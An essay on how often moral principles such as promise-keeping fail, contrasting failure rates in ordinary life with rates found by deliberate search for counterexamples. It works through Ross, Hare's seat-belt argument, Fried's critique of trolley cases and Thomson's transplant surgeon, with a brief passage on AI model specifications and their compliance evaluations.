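# How often moral principles fail: ordinary situations compared with deliberate search

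## What counts as a failure of a moral principle, and two ways to count failures

A moral principle is a general statement about how people ought to act. "Keep your promises" gives good guidance nearly all the time, but it has exceptions. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for coffee, and on her way she passes a child drowning in a pond. Nobody else is near, and she will miss the appointment if she stops to save the child. The principle requires her to keep walking, and that would be wrong.

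Philosophers have long used examples of this kind. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagined breaking a trivial engagement with a friend to prevent a serious accident or help its victims, and thought it obvious that such exceptions exist. Pietroski (1993), in *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory*, described Morty, who has promised to be at a station by 3:00 and comes across a badly injured child in an alley.

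People disagree about how much an example like this should count against the principle. Some would dismiss it because such things hardly ever happen. Others would say that even one exception makes the principle false as stated, and some would want to know whether somebody could cause the exceptions on purpose. Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The same principle can have a failure rate of one in ten thousand by one count and well over half by another, and both figures can be right.

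### Cases, verdicts and judges

A *case* is a situation described fully enough for a principle to give a *verdict* on it, that is, to require, permit or forbid some act. "She is late for an appointment" is not a case, because it leaves out whether she promised to be there and what she would have to give up to arrive on time. A principle *fails* in a case when its verdict differs from the correct one. Let F be the set of all cases in which "keep your promises" fails. F includes the drowning child case but not an ordinary coffee appointment where nobody needs rescuing on the way.

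Which cases belong to F depends on how strictly one reads the principle. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a critic of Ross, collected awkward examples of promises. In one, a sick musician has promised to put a new string on a friend's violin before five o'clock, and at a quarter to five the friend is dying. In another, a parishioner has promised to send the vicar a piano, and then learns that the concert it was meant for is off. Read literally, the principle still requires the musician to replace the string and the parishioner to send the piano. Ross answered in a later chapter, *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises* (1939), that each promise carried an unspoken condition. The friend had to be well enough to play, and the piano had to be of some use to the vicar. If the condition no longer holds, there is no promise to break, so on Ross's reading neither case belongs to F.

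Ross held that someone who stops to help at an accident still has a real duty to keep their appointment, but that a more pressing duty to relieve distress outweighs it. There is good reason to treat the pond the same way, instead of extending the earlier reply to it and saying that nobody promises to turn up for coffee whatever happens. If every exception becomes an unspoken condition of the promise, the principle can never fail, so there are no failures to count.

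Ross's principle was weaker than "always keep a promise". He held that keeping a promise is a *prima facie* duty, meaning that keeping a promise tends to make an act right, but whether the act is right overall also depends on everything else that matters morally about it. Pietroski compared such principles with the rule that a billiard ball moves in the direction in which something pushes it. A second push from the side will send the ball elsewhere, and nobody gives up the rule because of that, though anyone who holds it must explain why the ball went elsewhere. Pietroski thought that examples which easily refute the universal version of the promise principle leave the "other things equal" version untouched. That seems right, but the weaker version does not by itself settle what the woman at the pond should do, because somebody must first decide whether other things are equal. Only the plain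 version, "if you have promised to do something, do it", has failures to count.

A principle may also give no verdict. For example, "Keep your promises" does not determine how much someone who has promised nothing should give to charity. Such a gap in coverage does not count as a failure here.

Counting a principle's failures requires a *judge*, the person, panel or AI model whose verdicts stand in for the correct ones. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) describes a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, is willing to reconsider, makes allowance for personal bias, and can imagine each of the interests at stake as their own. Rawls refused to define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because the test would be circular if only people who already believed in a principle could judge it. He also wanted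 verdicts to be stable, so no verdict qualifies if a third of the competent judges decide a kind of case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest do not know. Even good judges make mistakes, so a count of disagreements between principle and judge is only an estimate of how often the principle fails.

Failures also differ in *severity*, meaning how bad it is to act on the principle's verdict when that verdict is wrong. A simple count gives every failure the same weight, even though walking past the pond lets a child die and fitting a violin string for a dying man, if one does read the promise literally, only wastes a few minutes.

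### Three questions about one principle

Knowing that F has members does not settle how often anyone runs into them. That depends on the *natural distribution*, written D: the relative frequency with which cases arise in a stated population of decisions, when nobody has selected them for being difficult. The population has to be stated because the answer changes with it. Ambulance crews, whose private appointments collide with emergencies fairly often, will have a different D from retired accountants. The *natural failure rate*, p, is the share of cases drawn from D in which the principle fails:

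p = D(F)

For the promise principle, the population could be all the occasions in a year on which adults in some country decide whether to keep a promise. In this example p is 1 in 10,000, a number invented for illustration. At that rate, a person who faces ten promise decisions a day would meet a failure about once every two years and nine months, and a city of a million such people would produce about a thousand failures a day.

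Ross once wrote that in "perhaps nine out of ten cases" in which he had made a promise, he had no difficulty in seeing that he ought to keep it. He was estimating how often the answer is obvious. This doesn't imply that the principle fails in one case out of ten, because in many of the less obvious cases it will still be right to keep the promise. The number was also a guess, made in passing in an argument about whose theory is easier to apply.

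A *search* is any process that picks cases because the principle is likely to fail in them. Examples include a philosopher thinking up counterexamples and a computer program that writes thousands of dilemmas and keeps the worst. The *search budget* is the number of cases the search may generate or examine before it returns its results. The *rate under search* is the share of returned cases in which the principle fails. If S is the distribution of cases that a given search returns with a given budget, this rate is S(F). F is the same set as before, but S gives its members different weights.

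It helps, then, to ask three questions separately.

- **Does any failure exist?** This asks whether F has at least one member. For the promise principle the answer is yes, and the child in the pond is enough to show it.
- **How often do failures arise when nobody selects the cases?** This asks for D(F). With the invented rate, the answer is 0.01%.
- **How often does a given search produce one?** This asks for S(F), and there is no answer until someone describes the search. Take a very simple one, which draws 10,000 promise decisions at random, shows them all to a judge who makes no mistakes, and hands over the single case that looks worst for the principle. It will hand over a real failure in about 63% of its runs, a figure that follows from p and the budget alone.

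The answers "yes", "0.01%" and "63%" are all true of the same principle at the same time. The two percentages differ because a simple search looked at many cases and kept the worst. Someone who heard only the 63% might wrongly suppose that promise-keeping is usually a mistake. But the 0.01% shouldn't reassure anyone who has to deal with the cases the search finds.

The answers constrain one another a little. If F is empty, both rates are zero, whatever the population and however large the budget. But p can be zero even when F has members, because a possible case may never arise in the population. A search that is free to invent cases may still find those members.

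Rawls's procedure mixes the question of how often principles fail with the question of whether they ever fail. He ruled out hypothetical cases and preferred cases likely to arise in ordinary life, because he thought people had had a chance to reflect on problems they know. This suggests an interest in the natural distribution of cases. But he also wrote that the only way to show a set of principles unsatisfactory is to show that there are considered judgments the principles conflict with or are silent on, which is a test of whether failures exist. Elsewhere in the same paper he asked only for a fit "by and large", and he didn't say how frequent failures must be before the fit is no longer good enough.

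### What the principle is for

How much a failure matters depends partly on what someone uses the principle for. A *criterion of rightness* is meant to state what makes acts right in every possible case. An example is classic utilitarianism, which says that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as great a balance of good over bad as anything else the agent could have done. A *decision procedure* is meant for people to follow in practice, and it may be a good guide without being right in every case. "Keep your promises" is a decision procedure when a busy person uses it as a guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of buying an index fund. An investment's total return determines how good it is, but an investor who tries to work out the best return before every purchase may well do worse than one who buys the whole market.

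Utilitarians have relied on this distinction since the beginning. Critics complained that nobody could add up all the consequences of every act, but Jeremy Bentham had already written that he did not expect people to go through his calculation before each moral judgment. Most consequentialists today similarly offer overall good as the standard and recommend simpler rules for daily use, partly because people who try to calculate tend to make mistakes. The encyclopedia's entry on *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* uses the plainer words "standards" and "guides".

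By definition, a criterion of rightness is a claim about every possible case, so any member of F contradicts it, however rare. A decision procedure is not such a claim, so we need some further argument to show that a rare failure is a reason to drop it. We cannot tell from a principle's wording which of the two it is meant to be. On Kant's view, as Ross reports it, the duty to keep promises has no exception for relieving distress. The pond case is a direct objection to that view, but a much weaker one to a parent who teaches a child to keep promises and trusts the child to recognise an emergency.

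Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but argues that it can be problematic to do so while denying those rules any part in what makes acts right. Ross would also have objected to treating a theory's ease of use as evidence that it is true. When Pickard-Cambridge recommended utilitarianism as the easier theory to apply, Ross replied that ease was irrelevant because moral philosophy aims to find out what rightness depends on.

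### Failing and being disobeyed

A moral principle fails when it gives the wrong verdict, whether or not anyone obeys it. If the woman forgets an ordinary coffee appointment, she disobeys "keep your promises", but the principle's verdict was still correct. If she walks past the child in the pond and arrives on time, she obeys the principle in a case where it fails. If she stops and saves the child, she disobeys it and acts rightly. Honest mistakes also count as disobedience, so someone who misreads a calendar and turns up on the wrong day has not discovered a flaw in promise-keeping. We therefore can't estimate p from how often people break their promises. That rate could be higher in a town of careless people than in a town of conscientious ones, even if F is the same in both.

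The difference now has some practical importance because companies train AI models on written principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and states that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it, which is a failure of obedience. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, makes the same admission and adds that parts of the thinking behind it will probably look misguided later, perhaps "even deeply wrong". This second admission concerns the principles themselves. More training can make a model follow a document more closely, but where the document is wrong, closer obedience makes things worse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that when training has taught a model something at odds with the Spec, staff may change either the model's behaviour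 or the Spec.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec. They used one of those models, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade all the answers, including its own. Compliance ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The remaining 28% and 11% are rates of disobedience. They do not measure whether the Spec's verdicts were correct, and a model could score 100% by following bad principles. Guo and Wolfe warn that they did not weight the scores by importance or by how often each situation comes up, so the scores do not show how often models disobey in ordinary use. They also wrote simple everyday prompts and left out trick questions, so the scores do not measure what a hostile search would find.

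Searches can also be much larger now, because AI systems can write and test moral cases in bulk. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, with more than 410,000 scenarios that set one value against another. A person writing a hundred such scenarios a day would need over eleven years to produce as many.

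## The case for judging a principle by how often it fails in ordinary life

Parents who teach a child to keep promises want the principle to guide the child well in ordinary life, where most promises are about small things. A sensible test for their purpose would measure how often the principle misleads the child in situations the child is likely to meet, and how much damage follows. The drowning child in the pond counts in that test, but as one rare and very serious case among thousands.

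The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued for this kind of test in *Moral Conflicts*, a 1978 lecture at Utah State University. His argument relies on a distinction between two levels of moral thinking.

### Hare's two levels

Hare imagines that he has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river at Oxford. A lifelong friend then turns up from Australia, for that afternoon only, and wants to see the colleges. Hare thinks he ought to keep his promise and ought to show his friend round, but he cannot do both. He may decide that, all things considered, he should go with the friend. He will still feel bad about breaking his promise, and he thinks a person who could do so without regret would be morally worse for it.

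People thinking at what Hare called the *intuitive* level apply fairly simple principles they learned while growing up, such as "keep your promises" and "don't tell lies". The principles have to be simple because people cannot learn very complicated ones, even as habits they couldn't put into words. They also have to be general, since no two situations are exactly alike and a principle is only useful if it covers many of them. Hare compared a person without such principles to a driver who has to work out at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. People under pressure also tend to "cook" their reasoning in their own favour. They can easily convince themselves that a lie which gets them out of trouble does a lot of good and hardly any harm.

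At the *critical* level, a person works out what to do in one particular situation, described in as much detail as matters, without relying on learned principles. Hare required them to be ready to make the same judgment about every situation exactly like it, including imaginary ones in which they have somebody else's place. Hare must be able to accept his decision about the picnic as if he were one of the disappointed children, and also as if he were the friend. He argued that nobody could accept a judgment on those terms unless it was the best on balance for everyone involved, which is the judgment a classic utilitarian would make.

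Hare called a being who could always think this way an archangel. It would have superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so it would need no learned principles. The opposite extreme is the "prole", a name Hare took from Orwell's *1984*, who cannot think critically at all and must get principles from other people. Real people are a mixture of the two. Hare held that the right act is whatever the archangel would choose, and that everyday principles help the rest of us approximate that choice. We also use critical thinking to select those principles, and the best set is the one that leads people who accept it to act most nearly as the archangel would.

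On this account, a learned principle fails when it leads to a different verdict from the archangel's. Hare expected some failures, because the world is too varied for any simple principle to fit all of it. He also thought people could break a principle on a particular occasion and still hold it. In one of his examples, he smuggles a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lies to the border guards about what is in the trunk. He is quite sure he ought to lie, and he feels guilty anyway. He has no reason to give up "don't tell lies" when he gets home.

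### The seat-belt argument

Every simple principle fails somewhere, so finding a failure is not by itself a reason to choose a different simple principle. Hare gave the example of seat belts, saying that if they reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational for anyone who wants to avoid injury to wear one. Someone who rejected a rule of always wearing a belt because an unconscious driver might have been thrown clear of a burning car without one would be arguing badly. Hare thought many philosophers argued just as badly when they rejected a moral principle because they could conceive of an unusual case in which it would require something plainly unacceptable.

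The percentages are not quite enough to establish the conclusion, because they leave out how much the risk changes. Let p again be the failure rate. Let g be the average benefit of following the rule where it gives the right verdict, and h the average harm of following it where it fails, both compared with having no rule. Following the rule does better on average when

(1 − p) × g > p × h

or, put another way, when h/g is less than (1 − p)/p. With p at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, which is 19. The harm in the bad cases must be more than 19 times the benefit in the good ones before the seat-belt rule loses.

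Whether a rule is worth following depends on how much it helps or harms, as well as how often. Suppose, using invented figures, that seat belts cut the chance of serious injury by 20 percentage points in the 95% of severe collisions where they help, and raise it by 40 points in the rest. Averaged over all severe collisions, the gain is 19 points and the loss is 2, so drivers should wear belts. Now suppose belts cut the chance by only 1 point where they help and raise it by 30 where they don't. The average gain is then 0.95 points and the average loss is 1.5, so wearing a belt increases the average risk even though it still helps in 95% of severe collisions.

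Hare's general statement of the argument includes severity. He said that anyone criticising an everyday principle has to balance the size of the good and bad effects against the probability of the cases in which they occur. This is a better test than his remark about coming as near as possible to the archangel's choices, if we read that remark as a simple count of matching choices. One set of principles might match the archangel in 999 cases out of 1,000 and get somebody killed in the remaining case. A second set might match in only 990 and make ten trivial mistakes. The first set has the higher count, but the second is better by Hare's weighing because its mistakes do so little harm.

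So rarity alone does not excuse a failure. At the invented rate of one failure in 10,000 promises, keeping every promise does more harm than good overall only if the average failure does more than 9,999 times as much harm as the average success does good. If every failure were like the pond, and keeping an ordinary promise did no more good than saving a friend half an hour's wait, the comparison would be between one child's life and about seven months of waiting, spread over 9,999 people. Most people would say that the child matters more. Ordinary promises do more good than that, since they let people rely on one another, and many failures are much milder than the pond. Still, keeping every promise whatever happens could do more harm than good even at a failure rate of 0.01%.

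The woman at the pond also differs from the driver in that she can see the child, while a driver has to put the belt on before knowing what kind of collision is coming, if any. She can therefore follow a third policy, which is to keep her promises but stop for people who are drowning. Hare's account allows for that because everyday principles can be overridden. But people who feel free to make exceptions will make some bad ones. If permission to make an exception for drowning children led people to break 100 promises in 10,000 for no good reason, and saved one child, it would still be well worth it. Permission to break a promise whenever something more useful comes up might not be, because the gains are small and people are good at fooling themselves about them. Exceptions seem most worth teaching when the stakes are high and the situation is hard to mistake.

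Hare weighed the effect of teaching a principle, which includes not only how often the principle fails but also what happens when people misapply or ignore it. A long principle full of exceptions might fail less often than a short one and still do more harm, because people would keep getting it wrong.

The choice of population can also make a failure rate misleading. Hare's 5% is a share of severe collisions. If one journey in 100,000 ends in a severe collision, belts do harm on only one journey in two million. This sounds far more reassuring, but the reasons for wearing a belt are the same. Belts do almost no good or harm on uneventful journeys, so counting those journeys lowers the average benefit along with the failure rate. An advocate could make nearly any principle look safe by counting enough occasions on which little was at stake.

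Hare thought that neglect of probabilities had done damage outside philosophy. A novelist such as D. H. Lawrence can describe a marriage in which fidelity makes people miserable so well that readers think such marriages are common and reject the principle. Hare believed that popular morality had got worse in this way, though he offered no evidence for it. Even if he was wrong about that, he was right that readers deciding whether to give up a principle need some idea of how common such marriages are, which they can't learn from a novel.

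### Why decent people recoil from strange cases

Hare also used the frequency of cases to defend utilitarianism itself. Its opponents often describe a sheriff who can bring about the best results by hanging an innocent man, and who somehow knows that nobody will ever find out. Utilitarianism seems to require the hanging, which nearly everyone finds appalling. Hare replied that we should expect this reaction. He said our moral intuitions are sound because they give acceptable guidance in common cases, where killing innocent people does terrible harm. A good upbringing therefore leaves people with a horror of such killing, which they will also feel in an uncommon case where it would be right.

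Hare gave a similar answer to a well-known example by Bernard Williams, a British philosopher and critic of utilitarianism. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, finds an officer named Pedro about to have twenty villagers shot. Pedro offers to let nineteen go if Jim will shoot one himself. Hare agreed that any decent person would have qualms about accepting. But he pointed out that Williams seemed at least to consider that Jim should shoot, and said that a utilitarian could accept both the qualms and the shooting.

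This is a fair reply to someone whose only evidence is the feeling of horror. If well-brought-up people would feel it whether or not the utilitarian verdict was correct, the feeling is weak evidence against the verdict. But the reply only weakens an objection and gives no reason to think that the sheriff should hang the man.

Hare also can't defend his utilitarian standard by saying that the sheriff's case is too rare to matter. He could say that in defense of "don't kill innocent people" as a principle to teach children, because that principle is for use in the actual world. But he required the judgments of critical thinking to hold in every precisely similar situation, including merely possible ones. If the sheriff really knows everything the story says he knows, and hanging the man is best for everyone overall, Hare has to accept that hanging him is right.

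### What trolley cases leave out

The cases of the sheriff and Jim resemble trolley problems. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can turn a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers have built many variations on this case and used people's reactions to refine principles about when it is permissible to harm someone. If principles should be judged by how often they fail in ordinary life, trolley problems are an odd place to look for evidence.

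Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, made that complaint at length in *What does matter?* (2012), where she listed what these examples have in common. Everyone knows for certain what each choice will lead to. The person choosing is always an individual, never an institution. The potential victims are particular people close by. The choice also happens only once, so readers need not ask what would happen if people applied the same principle to very many cases. Most harm outside crime comes instead from useful activities, such as driving down a city street or mowing a lawn, that carry a small risk to people nobody can identify yet.

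In one of her examples, we must decide whether to spend $5 billion on safety measures that would reduce deaths and serious injuries from one in every 10 million trolley trips to one in every 12 million. If passengers make 1.2 billion trips a year, a figure invented here for illustration, the measures would prevent about 20 deaths or serious injuries annually. Over thirty years they would prevent 600, at a cost of about $8 million each. A principle about whether a bystander may turn a switch doesn't determine whether that is too much.

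Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thought the problem went deeper than missing guidance. Contractualism, the theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, roughly tests a moral principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Scanlon compared people's complaints one against another, without adding them up, so that small benefits to many people could not outweigh a grave harm to one. The difficulty is deciding what the people complaining are assumed to know. If they know how things will turn out, then anyone who will die in a traffic accident has an overwhelming complaint against any principle that permits driving. The same goes for building bridges and nearly everything else people do. If they know only the risks, most of them will prefer the principle that gives them the best prospects. When the risks are spread fairly evenly, that is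 roughly the principle with the best total results, which brings back the adding up of harms and benefits that contractualists had hoped to avoid.

Fried adapted a case from the philosopher John Taurek to show how much it matters whether people know which rock they will be on. Five people are stranded on one rock and one person on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. Beforehand, each of the six has five chances in six of being in the larger group and will say that the rescuer should save the five. The person who turns out to be alone will almost certainly give a different answer.

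If Fried is right, ordinary life can be a much stricter test of principles than strange cases. The principle "never expose anyone to a risk of death for the sake of other people's convenience" seems to do well in dramatic examples with one victim and a trivial benefit. But it forbids almost every car journey, so its failure rate in traffic is close to 100%. Someone who spent years refining it on trolley cases might never notice this failure.

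Fried's argument about contractualism covers only harm to others, and she left open whether principles that refuse to add up benefits work better elsewhere. Some later contractualists have turned to judging risks in advance. In a review of *Facing Up to Scarcity*, Fried's 2020 book on related themes, Vallentyne reports that Fried considers this an improvement but still objects to giving absolute priority to whoever is worst off. Vallentyne also thinks Fried dismisses simplified examples too quickly, because hardly any moral philosopher relies on them alone and they let people study one factor at a time. Vallentyne's remedy for relying on too few kinds of case is to consider more kinds. That seems right, and it is compatible with Fried's complaint that philosophers have spent too little time on risk.

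Even Fried's examples are unusual in most people's daily lives. Crain (2023), in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*, pointed out that very few people decide how much a city spends on trolley safety, and that those who do may decide it once a year. Questions such as how often to visit elderly parents, whether to pass on gossip, or how to speak to a shop worker are far more common. Crain argued that trolley cases are badly suited to these questions because they offer a short list of terrible options and demand an urgent choice. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, replied that such examples are meant to test beliefs, not to model everyday decisions.

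Crain's second objection concerns the people in the examples. Crain asks students whether Smith, an unarmed bystander, must step in to stop a violent attack, and most say yes. Most say no when the bystander is an elderly man with a walking cane, or a woman of 100 pounds whose much larger husband is under attack. When Crain then asks them to describe Smith, they overwhelmingly describe an able-bodied man, though nothing in the example says so. Crain offers this as an illustration, not a rigorous experiment. It suggests that different readers can imagine different cases from the same brief description. That is a problem for anyone counting failures, but it also affects everyday examples such as "A colleague brags at lunch", which leaves out at least as much detail.

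The third objection is that people rarely choose from a list of options. Crain retells a story by Terry Dobson, an American studying the martial art aikido in Japan. A drunk man began threatening passengers on a Tokyo train, and Dobson got ready to fight him. An old man called the drunk over and asked about his family, and soon the drunk was sobbing about his dead wife. In Crain's reading, talking had not occurred to Dobson because three years of training had led him to see an opponent. This fits Hare's picture of everyday principles as trained dispositions, so a fair test of a principle should include whether people brought up on it notice the better option.

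Crain gives good reasons to draw cases from daily life, but not to weight them equally. If every decision counted the same, those about thank-you cards and small talk would far outnumber the rest. A principle that was right about all of them and wrong about torture would have a tiny failure rate for most people. Crain accepts that high-stakes choices deserve attention, and notes that something strikingly like Jim's predicament happened in Colombia in 1987. The severity-weighted comparison accounts for such events without overstating how common they are.

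### Who says which verdicts are failures?

This argument applies most directly to decision procedures, and it does not defend a criterion of rightness against counterexamples. Even for decision procedures, comparing failure rates requires a separate way to tell when a principle has failed.

This is easy to overlook in the seat-belt example, because everyone agrees that injuries are bad and hospitals can count them. There is no similar record of promises that people should have broken. Hare recognized this gap and answered that critical thinking fills it. He thought intuitions could not fill it because they come from our upbringing, and using them to judge whether that upbringing was any good would be circular.

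The obvious objection is that Hare's critical thinking gives utilitarian answers, so a failure rate calculated his way assumes that utilitarianism is true. Suppose a man has promised to go to his niece's school concert, but he could produce very slightly more happiness overall by spending the evening somewhere else, even after allowing for her disappointment and any loss of trust. A utilitarian says that "keep your promises" fails here. Somebody who thinks, as Ross did, that a promise has moral weight of its own may say that the principle gives the right answer. If 3% of promises were like this one, the utilitarian would put the failure rate at 3% or more, while the other person might put it at 0.01%, even if they agreed on every fact about what people promised and what happened next.

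Hare would deny that he had assumed utilitarianism. He thought it followed from the logic of moral words, once people apply their judgments to everyone's position, and he set out the full argument elsewhere. But the step from taking up everyone's position to doing what is best overall can be disputed. Scanlon's contractualist also considers how a principle looks from each person's position, but then compares individual complaints without adding them together. Fried's work on risk gives Hare some support, since it suggests that Scanlon's method fails for driving and bridge-building. It doesn't show that adding up benefits is right in the sheriff's case, where the victim is identified and nothing is uncertain. Fried herself was willing to grant that a theory might weigh consequences only within limits that it sets on other grounds.

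Hare also said that followers of Kant could use his two levels, choosing the everyday principles that best matched what an archangel applying Kant's categorical imperative directly would do. He expected clear-headed Kantians and clear-headed utilitarians to agree. They could certainly agree on the method, but a Kantian archangel who would never hang an innocent man will count different cases as failures. Hare's claim that the two archangels would agree depends on the derivation that his critics reject. There may also be acts that no benefit could justify to a Kantian. If so, h has no upper limit, and a principle that ever requires such an act loses the comparison, however rarely it does so.

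People who reject utilitarianism can still use the comparison with a different judge. They might ask a panel of people who meet Rawls's standards for competence, and count a failure wherever the panel clearly disagrees with the principle. Hare would object that this brings back the intuitions he wanted to check. His objection matters little in practice in a case like the pond, where utilitarians and nearly everyone else agree, but it matters much more in cases like the niece's concert. If those are common, the failure rate will depend heavily on who is judging.

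## The case that one sound counterexample is enough, however rare

Utilitarians and their critics can disagree about how often "keep your promises" fails, because they disagree about cases like the niece's concert. They don't have to settle those cases to find out whether the principle has exceptions, because one case in which keeping a promise is clearly wrong, such as the drowning child, is enough to show that it does.

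A principle that is supposed to hold in every case is false if F, the set of its failures, has even one member. This argument does not depend on the natural failure rate, p, which could be one in ten thousand or one in ten billion.

Mathematicians treat universal claims in the same way. Christian Goldbach conjectured that every odd number above 1 that isn't prime is the sum of a prime and twice a square. For example, 15 is 7 plus twice 4. The conjecture holds for every such number below 5,777 but fails at 5,777. That makes it false, even though the only other exception anyone has found is 5,993.

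Moral counterexamples are harder to establish than arithmetical ones. A counterexample is *sound* only if the principle covers the case, gives the verdict the critic claims, and is wrong to give it. Each of these conditions can be doubted, and some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, think a sufficiently attractive principle can be a reason to distrust our own verdict about the case. But if a counterexample is sound, the principle fails, however rare the case is.

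### The transplant surgeon

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made one such case famous. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), she asks the reader to imagine being a surgeon whose transplants always succeed. Five patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for a check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson had asked about the case said the surgeon must not take them anyway.

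If the principle "it is permissible to kill one person to save five" covers every situation in which there is no other way to save the five, it permits a surgeon to kill a visitor and transplant the visitor's organs into five dying patients. That would be wrong, so this version of the principle is false, even though few surgeons, if any, have ever faced such a choice.

People may find the principle attractive because of a different case, in which a trolley's brakes fail and the driver can steer away from five workmen towards one. Everybody Thomson asked agreed that the driver may turn. The surgeon's case is compatible with that verdict, and shows only that we can't generalise from the driver to everyone who could save five people by killing one.

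A defender of the principle might reply that the operation would do more harm than good in the long run, because people would stop going for check-ups. Philosophers add conditions to block such replies. *Counterintuitive intuitions* (2006), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, uses a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia in which the recipients come out healthy and nobody learns where the organs came from. Each added condition makes the story less likely to happen, but it also removes a way of explaining the verdict without giving up the principle. Philosophers' examples describe rare situations largely because philosophers are trying to test one thing at a time.

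The surgeon's case leaves open what we should believe instead. The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who had introduced the trolley problem in 1967, suggested that killing one person is worse than letting five die. On this view the surgeon must not operate, because operating would kill one person and doing nothing would merely let five die. The trolley driver will kill somebody either way, and so may choose to kill fewer. Thomson then changed the trolley case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw a switch to turn the trolley. Throwing the switch would kill one person and doing nothing would merely let five die, so Foot's principle forbids throwing it. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw it, and concluded that the principle was false.

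Another suggestion, which goes back to Kant, is that the surgeon wrongly uses the young man as a means. The surgeon needs his body, whereas the passer-by could still save the five if the man on the side track vanished. Thomson answered with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would hit them if the man's body didn't stop it. The passer-by now needs the man too, but Thomson couldn't believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

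Both of these refutations rest on the verdict that the passer-by may throw the switch. Thomson later decided that the passer-by may not, as Lillehammer notes in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection with the same title as Thomson's paper. In the same collection, William FitzPatrick argues that she should not have changed her mind. If her later view is right, the passer-by was never a sound counterexample to Foot's principle, although the logic was valid. The surgeon's case is more secure because so few people would allow the operation.

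### What strange examples are for

Stoner and Swartwood defend strange examples by pointing to this use of them. They call a wholly invented and heavily stipulated case a *fanciful example*, and the belief its author wants to test the *target belief*. Crain had objected that such examples look nothing like real decisions. Stoner and Swartwood reply that a randomised trial of a cancer drug doesn't resemble a conversation between an oncologist and a patient about what to do next, but it would be absurd for the oncologist to reject the trial for that reason. The trial's purpose is to find out whether the drug works, and the oncologist then uses the result in the conversation. They think fanciful examples likewise improve the beliefs that people bring to real decisions.

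Stoner and Swartwood also answer Crain's worry that readers fill in missing details for themselves. Even if all readers picture George Clooney as the surgeon, they still have a case in which they judge that killing one person to save five is wrong. Stoner and Swartwood offer a version in which the surgeon is Sara, a divorced mother of two with student loans and a strained relationship with her parents. It reads as a parody because none of these details affects whether she may murder a bystander for his organs. They accept that added details sometimes reverse the verdict, as happened with cases their own students wrote, and take this as a sign that the description is too thin. This suggests that any counterexample can be checked by adding plausible details and seeing whether the verdict changes.

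The drug trial is a good comparison, but it also raises a difficulty for the argument. If a trial recruits only patients under 65 who take no other medicine, its result could be correct for them but misleading for an 85-year-old with six prescriptions. The oncologist needs some reason to think the drug will work the same way in both. Similarly, someone who applies a conclusion from a fanciful example to everyday life needs some reason to think it holds there too.

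### When a rare case exposes a common mistake

Stoner and Swartwood give an example from probability in which an extreme case helps people see the right answer in a more ordinary one. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host opens one of the other two and shows that it is empty. You may then keep your door or switch. Switching is better, but many people think the chances are even. Nearly everyone can see that switching is better when there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones after you pick.

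With n doors, your first guess is right with probability 1/n, so switching wins with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 99% for a hundred doors and about 67% for three. The lesson of the hundred-door game carries over to the three-door game because the same calculation covers both. That calculation assumes the host knows where the prize is. If the host opened ninety-eight doors at random and happened not to reveal the prize, the two remaining doors would be equally likely to hide it. A small difference between two cases can therefore invalidate an inference from one to the other.

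The main moral example comes from the philosopher Peter Unger. Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti, an expensive car, and has parked it just beyond the end of a railway siding. He sees a child trapped on the main track and a train approaching. He can send the train onto the siding, which will destroy the car, or leave it alone, which will kill the child. He chooses to save the car. Nearly everyone thinks this is monstrous. The example is meant as a counterexample to the belief that large sacrifices for strangers are admirable but never a duty.

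Hardly anyone will ever be in Bob's position, but Stoner and Swartwood point out that people who believe morality can't demand much charity will plan their monthly budgets differently from people who don't. If the belief is wrong about Bob for a reason that also applies to those budgets, then it is wrong every month for anyone with money to spare, and most of them never notice.

On this view, a low recorded failure rate may only mean that the judges share an error. If researchers showed a sample of ordinary budget decisions to judges who had all grown up with the same belief about charity, the judges might report no failures even if the true rate were high. Bob's case may reveal the mistake because the judges have no habitual answer to it, so a rare case can be evidence about common ones.

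The inference from a rare case to common ones holds when the feature that makes the verdict wrong in the rare case is also present in the common ones, and nothing else in them cancels it. Bob is weighing a stranger's life against losing a lot of money, and perhaps someone who could give to an effective medical charity is too. But Bob is the only person who can help, knows that the switch will work, and has to pay only once. A donor shares the responsibility with millions of others, can't be sure what a gift will achieve, and will receive another appeal next month.

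We can test these differences by changing the story. Suppose Bob has ten neighbours who could each save the child by giving up a car, and they all refuse. Bob's choice to keep his car still looks monstrous. Now suppose that Bob does give up his car, but another child is on the track every week, and saving each one requires an equal sacrifice. Many people would be far less sure that he must keep making these sacrifices until he has nothing left. So the original case is strong evidence against the belief that large sacrifices are never a duty, but it is little help in deciding how much to set aside each month.

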